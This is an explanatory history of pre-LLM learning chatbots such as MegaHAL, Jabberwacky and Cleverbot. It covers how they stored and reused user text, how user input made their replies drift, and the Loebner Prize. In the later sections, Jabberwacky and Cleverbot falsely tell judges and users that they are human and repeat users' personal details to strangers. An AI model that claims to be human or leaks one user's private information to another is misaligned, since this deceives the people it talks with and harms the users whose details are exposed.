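# Chatbots that learned from their users before large language models, and how user input changed what they said

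## What a learning chatbot was, and how it differed from a scripted one

A chatbot is a computer program that carries on a typed conversation with a person. For most of their history, chatbots were scripted, meaning that their authors wrote the replies in advance or wrote patterns for producing them. From the 1990s, a smaller number of programs, called learning chatbots, stored what the public typed and made later replies out of it. The best known were MegaHAL, Jabberwacky, Cleverbot and SimSimi. Their authors decided how the program would store and reuse text but had much less control over the text itself, since anyone who found the bot could add to it, and the bot might repeat those words to a stranger a month later.

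All four appeared years before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

### ELIZA

The scripted chatbot goes back to ELIZA, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, compared its method to that of a foreigner with a good ear but very little English, who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and politely asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA used pairs of rules. One rule was a template that split the user's sentence around a keyword, and the other put some of the pieces after a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the template matched "you" and "me", and the program dropped everything before "you" and replied "What makes you think I hate you".

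Each keyword had a rank, and if a sentence contained several, the highest-ranked one determined which rule the program applied. "Everybody" could outrank "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or a reworked version of something the user had typed earlier. The keywords and rules together made up the script. The famous script imitated a psychotherapist, who can ask a basic question, such as what a boat is, without the patient assuming he doesn't know the answer.

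ELIZA "throws away each of its inputs", Weizenbaum wrote, except for a few remarks it saved to use when it found no keyword in what the user typed. A second user who loaded the same script therefore started with the same program as the first.

ELIZA followed a script that users could change, but not through ordinary conversation. Weizenbaum named the program after the Eliza of *Pygmalion* because a "teacher" could improve its speech, but he said almost nothing about how. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025, *ELIZA Reanimated*) ran an original version of the code on an emulated 1960s mainframe and found a complete teaching mode in it. When the user typed a plus sign, ELIZA printed PLEASE INSTRUCT ME. The user could then add a rule, replace one or change a keyword's rank, and afterwards save the altered script to disk. To do this, the user had to stop chatting and write rules in the program's own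 notation, which is closer to editing a script than to talking.

Near the end of his paper, Weizenbaum hoped for a successor to his program that would "converse with many people and learn something from each of them". He wanted it to learn facts about the world and to show people the limits of its knowledge. The learning chatbots that came thirty years later did converse with many people and keep something from each, but they kept mostly wording.

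Judging ELIZA as a chatbot is a little unfair. The word dates only from the mid-1990s, and Jeff Shrager argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for research on conversation between people and machines. ELIZA became known as a chatbot through its copies. One of them, only a couple of pages of code in the home-computer language BASIC, appeared in a hobby magazine in 1977. Lane and colleagues say it led to hundreds of further imitations.

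### Mark V. Shaney

In 1984 a program was posting under the name Mark V. Shaney to net.singles, a group on Usenet, the network of public discussion boards that preceded the web. Scientists, engineers and graduate students used the group to talk about dating, makeup and relationships. Bruce Ellis wrote the program, based on an idea by Don P. Mitchell at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The program built its posts from text in other people's posts.

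The name is a pun on "Markov chain". A Markov model here is a table of how often each word followed a given short sequence of words, which a program can use to generate new sentences. A. K. Dewdney explained this one in his *Scientific American* column of June 1989, which another reader later copied into a Usenet thread, Purshottam's *Request for parody of Wm Shakesp. Sonnet 130* (1994).

Ellis's program read a body of text and recorded every sequence of three words in the table. The first two words identified a row, which listed each word that had followed that pair and how often it had done so. To write, the program started with a pair of words and picked the next word at random from that pair's row, favoring words with higher counts. It added that word to the text, then repeated the process with the last two words.

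Dewdney gave an example with letters instead of words. Suppose that after the pair AB, the table gives B a probability of 0.1, C the same, and D the remaining 0.8. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.1 selects B, so drawing 0.0172 makes the text ABB, and the program next looks up the row for BB. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had done this with single characters at Bell Labs in the 1940s and got strings that resembled English statistically but contained few real words. Using whole words as the units ensures that every word is real. Ellis's program also treated a comma or full stop as part of the word next to it, which gave its sentences beginnings and ends. Dewdney estimated that about half of these sentences were grammatical.

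One of the program's posts included the phrase "spent an interesting evening with a grain of salt". Presumably one person had written about an evening "with a" person of some kind, another had advised taking a claim "with a grain of salt", and the program switched from the first post to the second at the shared words "with a". Every three-word sequence in the sentence came from something a person had written, though nobody on net.singles had written the whole sentence.

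Dewdney reported that some readers were furious and wanted someone to "pull the plug", while others asked whether they were looking at a secret artificial intelligence project. He thought a few might have taken Mark for a real and troubled man. Better evidence on that point comes from *Mark V Shaney* (Pike, 2025), a message to a mailing list on the history of Unix by Rob Pike, who worked at Bell Labs at the time. Pike recalled that some net.singles regulars had planned a dinner during a Unix conference and that someone asked whether Mark was attending and would like to join. He was writing some forty years later, and he offered the memory to explain a wilder story in which an angry reader drove to Bell Labs to confront the person behind the posts.

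Mark V. Shaney was not quite a learning chatbot, because it did not hold conversations, and the people whose words it used were writing for each other. But its output depended on its input, as the later bots' output did. Its posts mentioned eye shadow because the group's posts did, not because Ellis had programmed it to discuss the subject. When the same program processed an elementary chemistry textbook, it produced paragraphs about damp cloths and evaporation.

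### The shared store and drift

The later bots differed in what they saved. MegaHAL recorded which words followed which, much as Mark V. Shaney had, and composed new sentences from that record. Jabberwacky and its successor Cleverbot used retrieval, answering with stored lines that earlier users had typed. SimSimi let users enter teaching pairs, each a prompt and the reply the bot should give.

All of these bots put their users' text into a shared store, which they drew on to answer everybody. This was the main difference from ELIZA, whose small memory held one person's remarks for use in that same person's conversation. With a shared store, a thousand users can supply far more material than one author, but what one person types may reach another. Hutchens, who wrote MegaHAL, mentions in *how megahal works* a user who was unhappy at how much the bot had picked up about his private life.

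It also means that a bot's conversation can change while its code stays the same. Drift is a change over time, in any direction, in what a bot says, caused by what its users put into it. Hutchens reports that users taught MegaHAL to respond to sentences in French, Greek and Hebrew, among other languages, which counts as drift just as a turn towards insults would.

A chatbot that prints an offensive line has not necessarily drifted, because the user may have dictated the line. If a bot accepts a command such as "repeat after me" and prints back what follows, it need not have learned anything, and the next visitor may never see the line. Some of the most notorious tweets from Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, came about in this way. ELIZA constantly repeated people's words back to them without drifting. When told "my boyfriend made me come here", for example, it printed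 YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. But if the bot also saves the dictated words in its shared store, the command becomes another way of adding text, and the bot can later show the line to someone who never asked for it.

A learning chatbot's offensive replies may also have come from the text it started with. A nasty reply in a scripted chatbot is the fault of the script, not the users, and most learning chatbots could have the same fault because they too needed some initial text. MegaHAL could not answer until it had some, so Hutchens prepared a large collection of texts for it. He describes a user named Forrest who was incensed when the bot began quoting the screenplay of *Forrest Gump* at him. Most likely, the screenplay was in that collection and the user's name prompted the bot to quote it. If so, no other user had caused the offence.

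Showing drift therefore means showing that the bot's answers changed and that what users typed caused the change. A log that includes the original input would be enough to establish this. Answers to the same question on two dates would be weaker evidence, and would count only if the bot's operator had not altered the program in between. People who saved conversations with the early bots mostly saved the funny or shocking ones, and a single screenshot is not enough to distinguish drift from a dictated line or a bad starting text. Knowing how a bot stored its input at least shows which of these explanations were possible.

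### The Loebner Prize

Much of the incentive to build such programs came from one contest. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence in which a judge converses by text with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. In 1989 the manufacturer Hugh Loebner set up a prize to encourage people to attempt it. He promised $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program to pass, and a small award every year for the best entrant.

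The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. By Hutchens's account, there were six programs, four people and ten judges, none of whom had special training in computer science. Each judge ranked all ten contestants from least to most human-like. To win the grand prize, a program needed a higher median rank than at least one of the four people, and none achieved this. The best program that year won $1,500, according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* by Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee. That prize was later $2,000. The winner was a very simple variant of ELIZA, which was then twenty-five years old, according to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003).

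Academic researchers soon avoided the contest. Shieber argued in print that it should stop. The organising committee, led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, pressed Loebner to change the rules and resigned when he refused. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the prize "obnoxious and stupid". Salon, which openly sympathised with Loebner, thought the professors were embarrassed by how badly the programs did. Hutchens's explanation was that $2,000 was too little to interest a serious research group.

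One person with a computer could write a scripted chatbot in some free evenings. Hutchens wrote HeX, another ELIZA variant, in his spare time in under a month. He entered it in the 1996 contest partly for the money and partly to show what was wrong with the contest, and it won. Entrants needed no publications or theory of language, only a program that could pass for human during a short conversation. More than forty bots entered in 2002.

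A contest like that suited learning chatbots in one respect, because text typed by people already sounds human. Hutchens entered MegaHAL in 1998 to demonstrate a method other than template matching, and two characters from Jabberwacky won in 2005 and 2006. Scripted chatbots also kept winning. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reported that Steve Worswick had won the prize for the fifth time with Mitsuku. He had written most of its replies by hand.

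### From Mark V. Shaney to Tay

Jabberwacky opened to the public on the web in 1996 or 1997, and Cleverbot in 2006 or 2008, depending on the account. Part of the confusion probably arises because Rollo Carpenter wrote both bots and developed Cleverbot from Jabberwacky.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Mark V. Shaney posts to net.singles |
| 1988 | Carpenter begins the learning project that becomes Jabberwacky |
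| 1991 | The first Loebner contest takes place in Boston |
| 1996 or 1997 | Jabberwacky goes on the web |
| Early 1997 | MegaHAL goes on the web |
| 1998 | Hutchens enters MegaHAL for the Loebner Prize |
| 2002 | SimSimi starts in South Korea |
| 2005 and 2006 | Jabberwacky's characters George and Joan win the Loebner Prize |
| 2006 or 2008 | Cleverbot opens |
| March 2016 | Microsoft releases Tay on Twitter and withdraws it within a day |

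## MegaHAL: learning word sequences

MegaHAL used the same kind of table as Mark V. Shaney, but it had to reply to a user. Jason Hutchens, an engineer at the University of Western Australia, made it build each sentence around a word the user had just typed and choose its reply from hundreds of attempts. He named the program after HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. *Introducing MegaHAL* (Hutchens and Alder, 1998) explains the method in four pages. Hutchens also released the source code, which differs from the paper in a few places that affect what the program learned and printed.

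Several programs have been called MegaHAL. The notes to Hutchens's 2018 rewrite, *MegaHAL*, reproduce a Usenet post of 30 April 1995 announcing the third version of a program on his home page, now called MegaHAL. This version picked one word from the user's message, preferring words that had appeared rarely and not recently, and built a reply around it. When someone typed "My name is Jason", it replied that Alan Turing was "a girlie, just like my dear mama". Hutchens traced this reply to a discussion of Turing and Monty Python's Lumberjack Song, which the program had combined.

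Hutchens wrote the report *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997) before the Loebner contest of April 1996. In it he says that many thousands of people had already talked to an early version of MegaHAL on the web, so the paper's date of early 1997 for the web version must refer to a later release. He also entered MegaHAL in the 1996 contest, expecting it to come last. HeX, the scripted program that won that year, included a MegaHAL routine for when no scripted reply fitted.

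### How it stored a sentence

MegaHAL first converted the message to capitals, then split it into words and the separators between them. One user in 1997 typed "Roentgen discovered the X-rays.", which splits into ten symbols: ROENTGEN, a space, DISCOVERED, a space, THE, a space, X, a hyphen, RAYS and a full stop. Because MegaHAL learned separators as well as words, it also picked up typing habits. If a user always put two spaces after a full stop, MegaHAL would do the same.

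The symbols then went into two Markov models. One counted which symbol came after each run of symbols, and the other counted which came before it. In the paper, each run is four symbols long. Every second symbol is a separator, so four symbols cover two words, the same amount of context that Mark V. Shaney used. Hutchens and Alder say that output needs at least this much context to resemble natural language.

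The setting is five symbols in the source code of the contest version, Hutchens's *MegaHAL v8* (1997). Somebody later adapted that copy for a chat program, but a separately maintained copy, Hutchens's *MegaHAL* (1998), has the same setting. The difference is small because the five symbols before a word still contain only two words.

The program learned a sentence by stepping through it forwards and then backwards, adding one to a count at each step. Its tables did not record who had typed the sentence or when, and the 1997 code has no function for removing a sentence. The program skipped messages of five symbols or fewer, so it did not learn from "Shut up", which is four symbols including the full stop the program added, but it did learn from "You are stupid", which is six.

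MegaHAL could hold only about 65,000 different words, according to *Hailo* (2010), an announcement by two programmers who had rewritten it for their own chat channel. The original also kept everything in memory, where some 200,000 lines of their chat took up around 600 megabytes. They found that it handled characters outside the basic English set very badly. Users who taught it Hebrew or Japanese therefore probably typed in Latin letters, since the 1997 code would generally have treated other scripts as punctuation.

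### How it built candidate replies

A Markov model on its own produces sentences about nothing in particular. To make its reply relate to the user's message, MegaHAL took keywords from the message. It discarded very common words such as "the", "and" and "what", then replaced some of the others with words more likely to appear in an answer, such as "my" with "your" and "why" with "because".

MegaHAL then chose a keyword at random. The forward model continued from the keyword to the end of the sentence, symbol by symbol, and the backward model worked from the keyword to the beginning. With a forward model alone, every reply would have had to start with the keyword. For example, the question "Who discovered the X-rays?" leaves roughly the keywords DISCOVERED, X and RAYS. Starting from DISCOVERED, the forward model can add "the X-rays" and the backward model can put "Roentgen" in front.

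The program draws each symbol at random, but the code favours keywords much more heavily than the paper suggests. It moves through the symbols that have followed the current context and picks the first unused keyword it reaches, regardless of how often that word has followed the context. Suppose only two words have followed some context, a keyword once and another word 19 times. An ordinary Markov draw would pick the keyword 5% of the time, but working through the code's procedure gives a little over half.

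The program repeated this for a second or two, producing many hundreds of candidates per second by Hutchens and Alder's account. They describe it as learning the user's message after displaying a reply. In both copies of the code, however, it learns the message first, so the user's own words are already available for the reply. The code therefore rejects any candidate identical to what the user has just typed, though one that differs by a single word passes this check.

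MegaHAL's "ban" file has a misleading name. It lists words that the program could not use as keywords to start a reply, but MegaHAL still learned and printed them. Nothing in the published code stopped it from learning or using obscenities.

### How it chose among them

Out of all these candidates MegaHAL displayed the one whose keywords carried the most information, in the sense Claude Shannon gave the word. The paper's formula is

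I(w|s) = −log₂ P(w|s)

Here w is a keyword, s is the run of symbols next to it, and P(w|s) is the share of occurrences of s in which w appeared with it. The result is measured in bits. The less often a word appears in a given context, the more information it carries there.

Suppose the program has recorded "the love of" 20 times, followed by "money" 19 times and by "Jesus" once. A user sends a message containing both words, and the program produces one candidate reply with "the love of money" in it and another with "the love of Jesus". "Money" scores −log₂(19/20), or 0.07 bits, and "Jesus" scores −log₂(1/20), or 4.3 bits. If nothing else affects the scores, the program chooses the reply with "Jesus", even though "money" followed the phrase 19 times as often.

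| How often the keyword has followed this context | Information |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 times | 9.97 bits |
| Once in 20 times | 4.32 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit |
| 19 times in 20 | 0.07 bits |
| Every time | 0 bits |

The last row means that even a strange phrase can score zero. If a phrase has occurred only once, any context in it that occurs nowhere else has been followed by only one word, so that word's probability is 1 and its score is zero. A keyword scores higher where a different word usually appears, which tends to happen where two people's sentences share a couple of words.

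These joins produce the originality that Hutchens and Alder wanted, but also much of the nonsense. One reply they print includes the words "resolve some of my thumbs, something wicked this way comes". In *Macbeth*, a witch says "By the pricking of my thumbs, something wicked this way comes". Someone else had presumably written something like "resolve some of my problems", and the program switched from that sentence to the *Macbeth* line at "of my".

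The 1997 code uses a more complicated score. For each keyword, it averages up to five probabilities and takes the logarithm of the result. The probabilities are the word's frequency in the whole store and its frequency after the one, two, three and four symbols before it. A keyword from a phrase typed only once might have probabilities close to zero for the shorter contexts and 1 for the longest, so the average is about 0.2 and the keyword scores 2.3 bits instead of 0. A keyword that followed the longest context once in 20 times, and is otherwise rare, has an average of about 0.01 and scores 6.6 bits. The scoring therefore still favors joins, but a sentence that only one person ever typed can still be chosen.

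At the start of a reply there are no earlier symbols, so the code scores a keyword there by its overall frequency alone. A word that makes up one in 50,000 symbols scores 15.6 bits in that position. The effect is slightly weaker at the end of a reply, where it occurs because the code scores every candidate a second time from back to front. This must have favoured replies that began or ended with the user's rarest word. The paper doesn't mention the effect, and it may well have been unintended.

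The code adjusts a reply's score for the number of keywords, but not for its length in words. It adds up the scores from both passes, so each keyword contributes two scores. If there are eight or more scores, which takes at least four keywords, the program divides the total by the square root of one less than the number of scores. If there are sixteen or more, it also divides by the number of scores. If every keyword earned 10 bits over the two passes, a reply with three keywords would score 30, a reply with four would score 15, and a reply with eight would score 1.3. Without some such rule, long, rambling replies with every keyword crammed in would tend to score highest.

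Words that were not keywords did not affect a candidate's score. If a user asked about football, the program scored "football" in each candidate and ignored any insult in the same sentence.

### How few messages could change a reply

Hutchens and Alder did not test how much input it took to change MegaHAL's answers. The estimates here are inferences from the algorithm, and they differ greatly between rare and common topics.

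On a rare topic, one message can determine what the bot says. Suppose the first person ever to mention a theremin to the bot types "I think a theremin is a kind of parrot". If the next person types only "A theremin?", which is too short for the program to learn, the program must build its reply on the parrot sentence, because its tables contain no other words around "theremin". It has only one possible next word until the keyword drops out of the context, so at least two words on either side will come out as the first person typed them, and often the whole sentence will. The published code learns a longer question, such as "What is a theremin?", before answering it, which gives the program another sentence to draw on. The program would reject an exact echo of the question, but it might print an altered version instead of anything about parrots.

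In the best-documented conversation with MegaHAL, from mid-1997, an anonymous user told it that Roentgen discovered the X-rays, and it replied that Roentgen had won the Nobel Prize for physics in 1900. (He won it in 1901, so either the stored text was wrong or MegaHAL had joined parts of different sentences.) The user then asked who discovered the X-rays, and MegaHAL repeated the user's earlier sentence in capitals. Hutchens and Alder describe this as successfully teaching the program some basic facts. MegaHAL had stored the words of the sentence, and the question shared most of its keywords with them. If the user had typed that Edison discovered the X-rays, MegaHAL could just as easily have repeated that.

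On a common topic, a new sentence competes with many earlier ones. Suppose the word "music" has occurred 1,000 times and one more person types a sentence containing it. An unweighted draw starting from "music" would follow the new sentence about once in a thousand attempts. If MegaHAL generates 500 candidates this way, the chance that at least one uses the new wording is about 40%, and that candidate must then outscore the other 499. If the new sentence is no more surprising than the rest, it will almost never appear.

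Repeating a sentence gets it into more candidate replies but lowers its score. The more often "music" occurs in a certain phrase, the better the phrase predicts the word, and the fewer bits the word adds to the score. A hundred people typing different rude sentences about music would therefore influence the replies much more than one person pasting the same line a hundred times, since each sentence offers new places to join phrases and none becomes predictable. For one in ten replies on a topic to come from new material, roughly one in ten of the stored wordings on that topic would have to be new.

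This is why the starting text mattered. For the 1998 Loebner contest, Hutchens wrote some of it himself to give the bot a personality, with a false name, age and occupation. He added encyclopaedia material from the web on geography, music, sports, films and history, dialogue from film and television scripts, lists of popular quotations, sentences from the transcripts of earlier contests, and a little text in languages other than English. The 2018 rewrite offers the same program with ready-made stores, including ones for Sherlock Holmes and the diarist Samuel Pepys, which shows how much the starting text determined the bot's character.

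A starting text slows drift by diluting what users add. If it contains 500 sentences about films, the first sentence a user types about films is only one of 501. It has no such effect on subjects it leaves out, such as theremins or a particular user's name. MegaHAL's starting text probably also said little about the bot's own identity. Hutchens could write only so many sentences giving MegaHAL a name, whereas people chatting with strangers often type "my name is", and each of them would have added another name that the program could give when asked for its own.

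### What happened on the web

By 1998 hundreds of people were talking to MegaHAL every day. Hutchens and Alder report that many took offence at what it printed and that some believed it had insulted them personally. They give no figures for this. Their evidence is a page of anecdotes chosen because they were striking, and they don't say how many conversations they read.

The anecdotes may also concern an older program than the one the authors describe. The change log in the published code has an entry for 28 October 1997 in which MegaHAL is "babbling nicely, but without keywords". Yet the X-ray conversation took place months earlier, and the authors attribute other replies in it to the keyword mechanism. Most likely Hutchens rewrote the program during 1997 while an earlier version stayed online. If that version resembled the one he announced in 1995, it also used keywords, but it is unclear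 whether it scored replies in the same way as the published code.

One visitor was a clergyman who spent hours teaching MegaHAL about the love of Jesus and constantly got blasphemous replies. The paper doesn't explain why, but other users may have typed the name as a swear word. If so, each message the clergyman sent would have made "Jesus" a keyword again, and MegaHAL would have drawn on their sentences as well as his. His persistence would have made things worse, because the published scoring rule favored replies in which keywords were unexpected. Once "the love of" had led to "Jesus" 19 times in 20, the name would have scored only 0.07 bits in that phrase, less than in almost any place where it was unexpected. The users who typed the blasphemy need not have aimed it at a clergyman, and had probably left long before he arrived.

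The man who was annoyed at how much MegaHAL had learned about his personal life had presumably seen it repeat his own sentences. Personal details are a rare topic in the sense above. His surname or street might have entered the store only once, in one sentence, and anyone who typed that word could have got the sentence in reply. The paper doesn't record whether anyone did. Hutchens couldn't easily have removed the sentence without rebuilding the tables from text that left it out.

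Some of MegaHAL's offensive replies simply repeated a rude word the user had just typed. According to Hutchens and Alder, most users were satisfied with typing in rude words to see how the program would respond. Because it built its replies around the user's keywords, it was quite likely to return the same word in a new sentence. This could happen on the first day, before anyone had tampered with the store, provided that the starting text contained the word or the program had just learned it from the message. It is closer to ELIZA's echo than to drift. Rude sentences of three or more words did go into the tables, and from there they could reach users who had typed nothing rude, though the paper gives no example of this.

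The replies in other languages are somewhat better evidence of learning. MegaHAL answered the French sentence "L'amour est une passion humaine" by saying that "la Langidoce" was "une petite jeunne fille" (a little young girl). The misspelling "jeunne" looks much more like somebody's typing than a passage from a book, though a French reply alone does not prove that users had taught it French, because its starting text for the contest included some foreign material.

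Owners of private copies could see the effect of input more directly, because they knew who had supplied it. In an undated forum post, *Pearls of wisdom from Hal (not Briston)*, a person who had kept MegaHAL for about a year says that how polite it is depends on what you feed it, and that his copy has a "filthy vocabulary". He then posts his favourite examples, so this too is a selection of the funniest lines, but few people could have supplied the input to a private copy.

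Hutchens never claimed much for MegaHAL. The source code's header describes its purpose as simulating conversation with "a psychotic computer", and one web user who had experience with people in psychotic crises made the same comparison unprompted. Hutchens and Alder wrote in their paper that MegaHAL mostly generates gibberish, that it answers appropriately only by coincidence, and that people remember the coincidences. They thought that when users felt insulted, the reaction might reveal more about the users than about the program. That may be true, but MegaHAL was repeating things people had typed, including deliberate insults.

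MegaHAL lost the 1998 contest to a program by Robby Garner, another hobbyist. Hutchens looked back on the contest in "Conversation Simulation and Sensible Surprises", a chapter in *Parsing the Turing Test*, edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2009). By then he thought that entering HeX to embarrass the contest had been "a rather unkind trick" on Hugh Loebner. Before writing HeX, he had studied the transcripts and found that judges gave higher marks to opinionated, short-tempered people, so he made the program rude on purpose.

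He advised future entrants to draw the judge into trading insults. He wrote that programs that work from keywords are "frustratingly good at arguments" because they ignore most of what anyone says to them. He also told entrants never to try anything innovative, because nobody who did had ever won. After the contests he joined Artificial Intelligence Ltd, where he worked on a "child machine", Turing's idea of a program that would learn language from scratch.

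## Jabberwacky and Cleverbot: answering with earlier users' lines

Jabberwacky and Cleverbot replied with whole lines that earlier users had typed, whereas MegaHAL composed new sentences. In Radiolab's 2011 radio programme *Talking to Machines*, the host asked where one of Cleverbot's replies had come from. Rollo Carpenter, who wrote both bots, answered that a single person had once typed it.

Because Jabberwacky and Cleverbot reused whole lines, they avoided MegaHAL's broken grammar. But users often mentioned their name, sex or home country, or their opinion about who they were talking to, and the bots repeated these details unchanged to strangers.

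### Starting from an empty database

Carpenter's first chat program, written when he was about sixteen, was scripted. In a note for the Loebner contest, included at the end of the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008), he dates the learning program to 1988, when he says he saw that a feedback loop could let a machine borrow its users' intelligence. (His company, Existor, gives 1982 for the idea.) At first the program could only repeat the first thing anyone had typed to it. Its second reply was a choice between the first two things typed, and its third a choice among the first three. For nine years only Carpenter and a few friends talked to it, in a few thousand conversations, before he put it on the web.

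Existor's *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016) uses an imaginary version of Cleverbot that starts with no data to explain how the program reuses its users' lines. Each time the user types something, the program stores its own previous line and the user's answer as a row in its database. It then looks for a reply among the users' lines it has stored.

| User types | Stored as an answer to | Bot can now choose from | Bot prints |
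|---|---|---|---|
| hello | nothing (start of a conversation) | hello | hello |
| how are you? | hello | hello; how are you? | how are you? |
| fine, thanks | how are you? | hello; how are you?; fine, thanks | any of the three |

Existor's example stops after the second row, and the third row continues it by the same rule. On the second turn the bot repeats the user's question because it has almost nothing else to print. This looks stupid, but it gets the user to answer, so the bot can reply "fine, thanks" to the next person who types "how are you?"

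Cleverbot learned to reply by reusing what earlier users had typed to it. Most of its odd behaviour follows from the fact that those lines were written by people who were talking to a machine.

### Matching the whole conversation

By 2011 many people had answered "how are you?", and Cleverbot selected its reply from their answers. In Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, Carpenter says the program used the whole conversation to choose the most suitable of perhaps tens of thousands of stored responses. Suppose one person had answered "tired of revising" after talking about exams, and another had answered "great, we won" after talking about football. If the current user has been complaining about exams, the bot should print "tired of revising", because the first conversation overlaps more with the current one.

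The program compared whole lines as strings of characters, millions of times for every reply, looking for the past conversations that had the most in common with the current one. It had no grammar and did not search for keywords, and Existor says it hardly worked with words at all.

The chatbot had to accept near matches because it often had no exact match. When Existor examined 50 million lines, it found 24 million different ones. Of these, 18 million, or 36% of all the lines examined, appeared only once, even though Existor had removed capitals and punctuation and the average line was only three words long. Whole conversations repeat much less often than single lines. If people chose from just ten possible lines at every turn, there would still be ten billion different ten-line conversations.

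A 2006 transcript shows what a near match could look like. The Register's *Do Artificial Intelligence Chatbots look like their programmers?* prints part of a judge's conversation with Joan, one of Jabberwacky's characters. While arguing about the angles of a triangle, the judge typed that it was not a question of opinion but a matter of physics and maths. Joan replied, "A five-ounce bird could not carry a one-pound coconut." In *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, that line comes just after "It's not a question of where he grips it" and a remark about weight ratios. Most likely, an earlier user had recited the film to Jabberwacky, and the judge's sentence was similar enough to the film's to trigger the next line.

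Cleverbot had fewer earlier lines to match when a user raised a new subject. When the Radiolab team typed that an asteroid had hit their house that morning, it replied "I woke up at 1:00 pm this afternoon." Presumably no earlier user had reported an asteroid, and only the end of the sentence closely resembled anything in the database. A maker of a rival bot wrote in Game Developer that this kind of program reuses what people have said to it "when vaguely appropriate".

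Existor does not disclose the matching algorithm, which it calls beyond the scope of its article. It also doesn't say how heavily the program weighted earlier lines relative to the latest one, whether it chose at random among several good matches, or how soon it could use a new line in replies. Live Science reports that the public version searched the database three times per reply and a version for contests searched it 42 times.

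This makes it impossible to work out how many messages it would take to change one of Cleverbot's replies, whereas MegaHAL's code allows a rough estimate. On a rare subject, one person's lines could probably decide the reply, as with MegaHAL. For a common question such as "how are you?", the effect of repeated lines would depend on the missing selection rule. If the program picked at random among equally good matches, an answer stored a hundred times would be a hundred times as likely to appear as an answer stored once. If it always took the best match, the extra copies would make no difference unless the conversations around them also fitted the current one.

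### How much the bots stored

Existor gave these figures in January 2016:

| Interactions | Number |
|---|---|
| Held since 1996 (estimate) | 7 to 8 billion |
| Kept | about 1.4 billion |
| Used to choose replies | 279 million |
| Added per day | 4 to 7 million |

An interaction here is one line from the bot plus the user's reply, so 1.4 billion interactions contain nearly 3 billion lines. Existor confuses the two in its introduction, which gives the total as 3 billion interactions.

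The 279 million formed the active data set, the part of the stored conversations that the bot could answer from, and made up 3 or 4% of everything people had typed to it. Existor says the rest was left out because of the cost of searching it and because filters kept out most swearing and sexual language.

The 279 million figure also seems to be old, since Existor gives the same total for October 2015 and 320 million for 2 December. At 4 to 7 million a day, people would have added about 130 to 430 million interactions between the two counts. If the 41 million extra rows came from these interactions, between a tenth and a third of new input was reaching the active set. This estimate is rough because Existor may also have brought in older conversations or bought more hardware.

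At this size, no single user could have much effect on the store as a whole. Even if every new interaction had entered the active set, one day's input from all users would have made up only about 2% of it, and a conversation of thirty interactions about one nine-millionth.

### Claiming to be human

Jabberwacky often claimed to be human. Carpenter and Antonella De Angeli, a researcher at the University of Manchester, explained why in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, a paper from about 2005 on how people treated the bot. Most of the people who had talked to it had made the same claim. The bot also accused its users of being robots, which is what they had called it.

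The bot can claim to be human because it reuses what people have typed. Visitors keep asking whether it is a robot, so "Are you a robot?" enters its table of stored lines. The bot later asks a visitor the same question, the visitor types "No, I'm a human", and the program stores that as an answer. When the bot gives this answer to someone else, it is false, although it was true of the person who typed it.

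At the 2008 Loebner contest, a judge asked Jabberwacky whether it was a robot, and it answered, "No, I'm a human." Carpenter had entered the ordinary code from his website, with the lines users had typed there over ten years, so the contest is fair evidence of what the public bot did. The University of Reading's file contains twelve conversations, each about five minutes long. In two of them Jabberwacky denied being a machine, and in two others it told the judge that the judge was a computer or a computer program. In a fifth, it printed "I can't eat I am a computer", which an earlier user may have typed as a joke when the bot asked about food.

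In one denial, Jabberwacky told the judge, "We've been through this already. I am not a robot." They had not discussed it before. The reply sounded irritated because it repeated the words of an earlier user, who had probably typed them after the bot kept asking the same question.

In an exchange that De Angeli and Carpenter recorded in August 2005, the roles of user and bot are reversed from the start. A user typed that they wanted to have dinner with Jabberwacky, and it replied "You are a computer you can't walk!!!" An earlier user must have typed this to the bot, perhaps because it had proposed going somewhere.

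The bot's own replies could also add to its stock of claims to be human. When it told a person "You are a computer", the person was likely to type a denial, and the bot stored that denial for reuse. This is an inference from the design, because nobody has published counts that would show whether such claims became more frequent over the years.

Cleverbot's website stated that visitors were talking to a bot. Carpenter told Radiolab that he still got several emails a day from people who thought the site was secretly connecting them to other humans. He conceded that there was some truth in this. The replies they read were lines that people had typed in earlier conversations.

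At a public test in India in September 2011, thirty volunteers each held a four-minute typed conversation, half of them with Cleverbot and half with a person. The volunteers and an audience watching on large screens voted, rating Cleverbot 59.3% human and the people 63.3%, according to a New Scientist report reproduced in Know Your Meme's *Cleverbot*. Live Science wrongly reported that Cleverbot had fooled 59% of those who talked to it. Only about fifteen people had talked to it, and the rating was based on 1,334 votes. The test also used the contest version of Cleverbot, which was more powerful than the one on the website.

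### Inconsistent names and facts

When a judge asked Jabberwacky about itself in the last of the 2008 conversations, it agreed that it was female, then described itself as a man of about thirty. It said it came from Norway, lived in Canada and was a wealthy banker, but when the judge asked what a banker does, it replied "I'm not a boy so I don't know." Earlier that day it had told other judges that it was from Estonia and from California.

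Each answer is reasonable for some person, but the answers came from different people, and the program kept no record of facts about itself that could have made them consistent. Existor admits that Cleverbot "forgets names and preferences", though "forgets" is not strictly accurate, because Cleverbot had stored people's sentences and not a name of its own.

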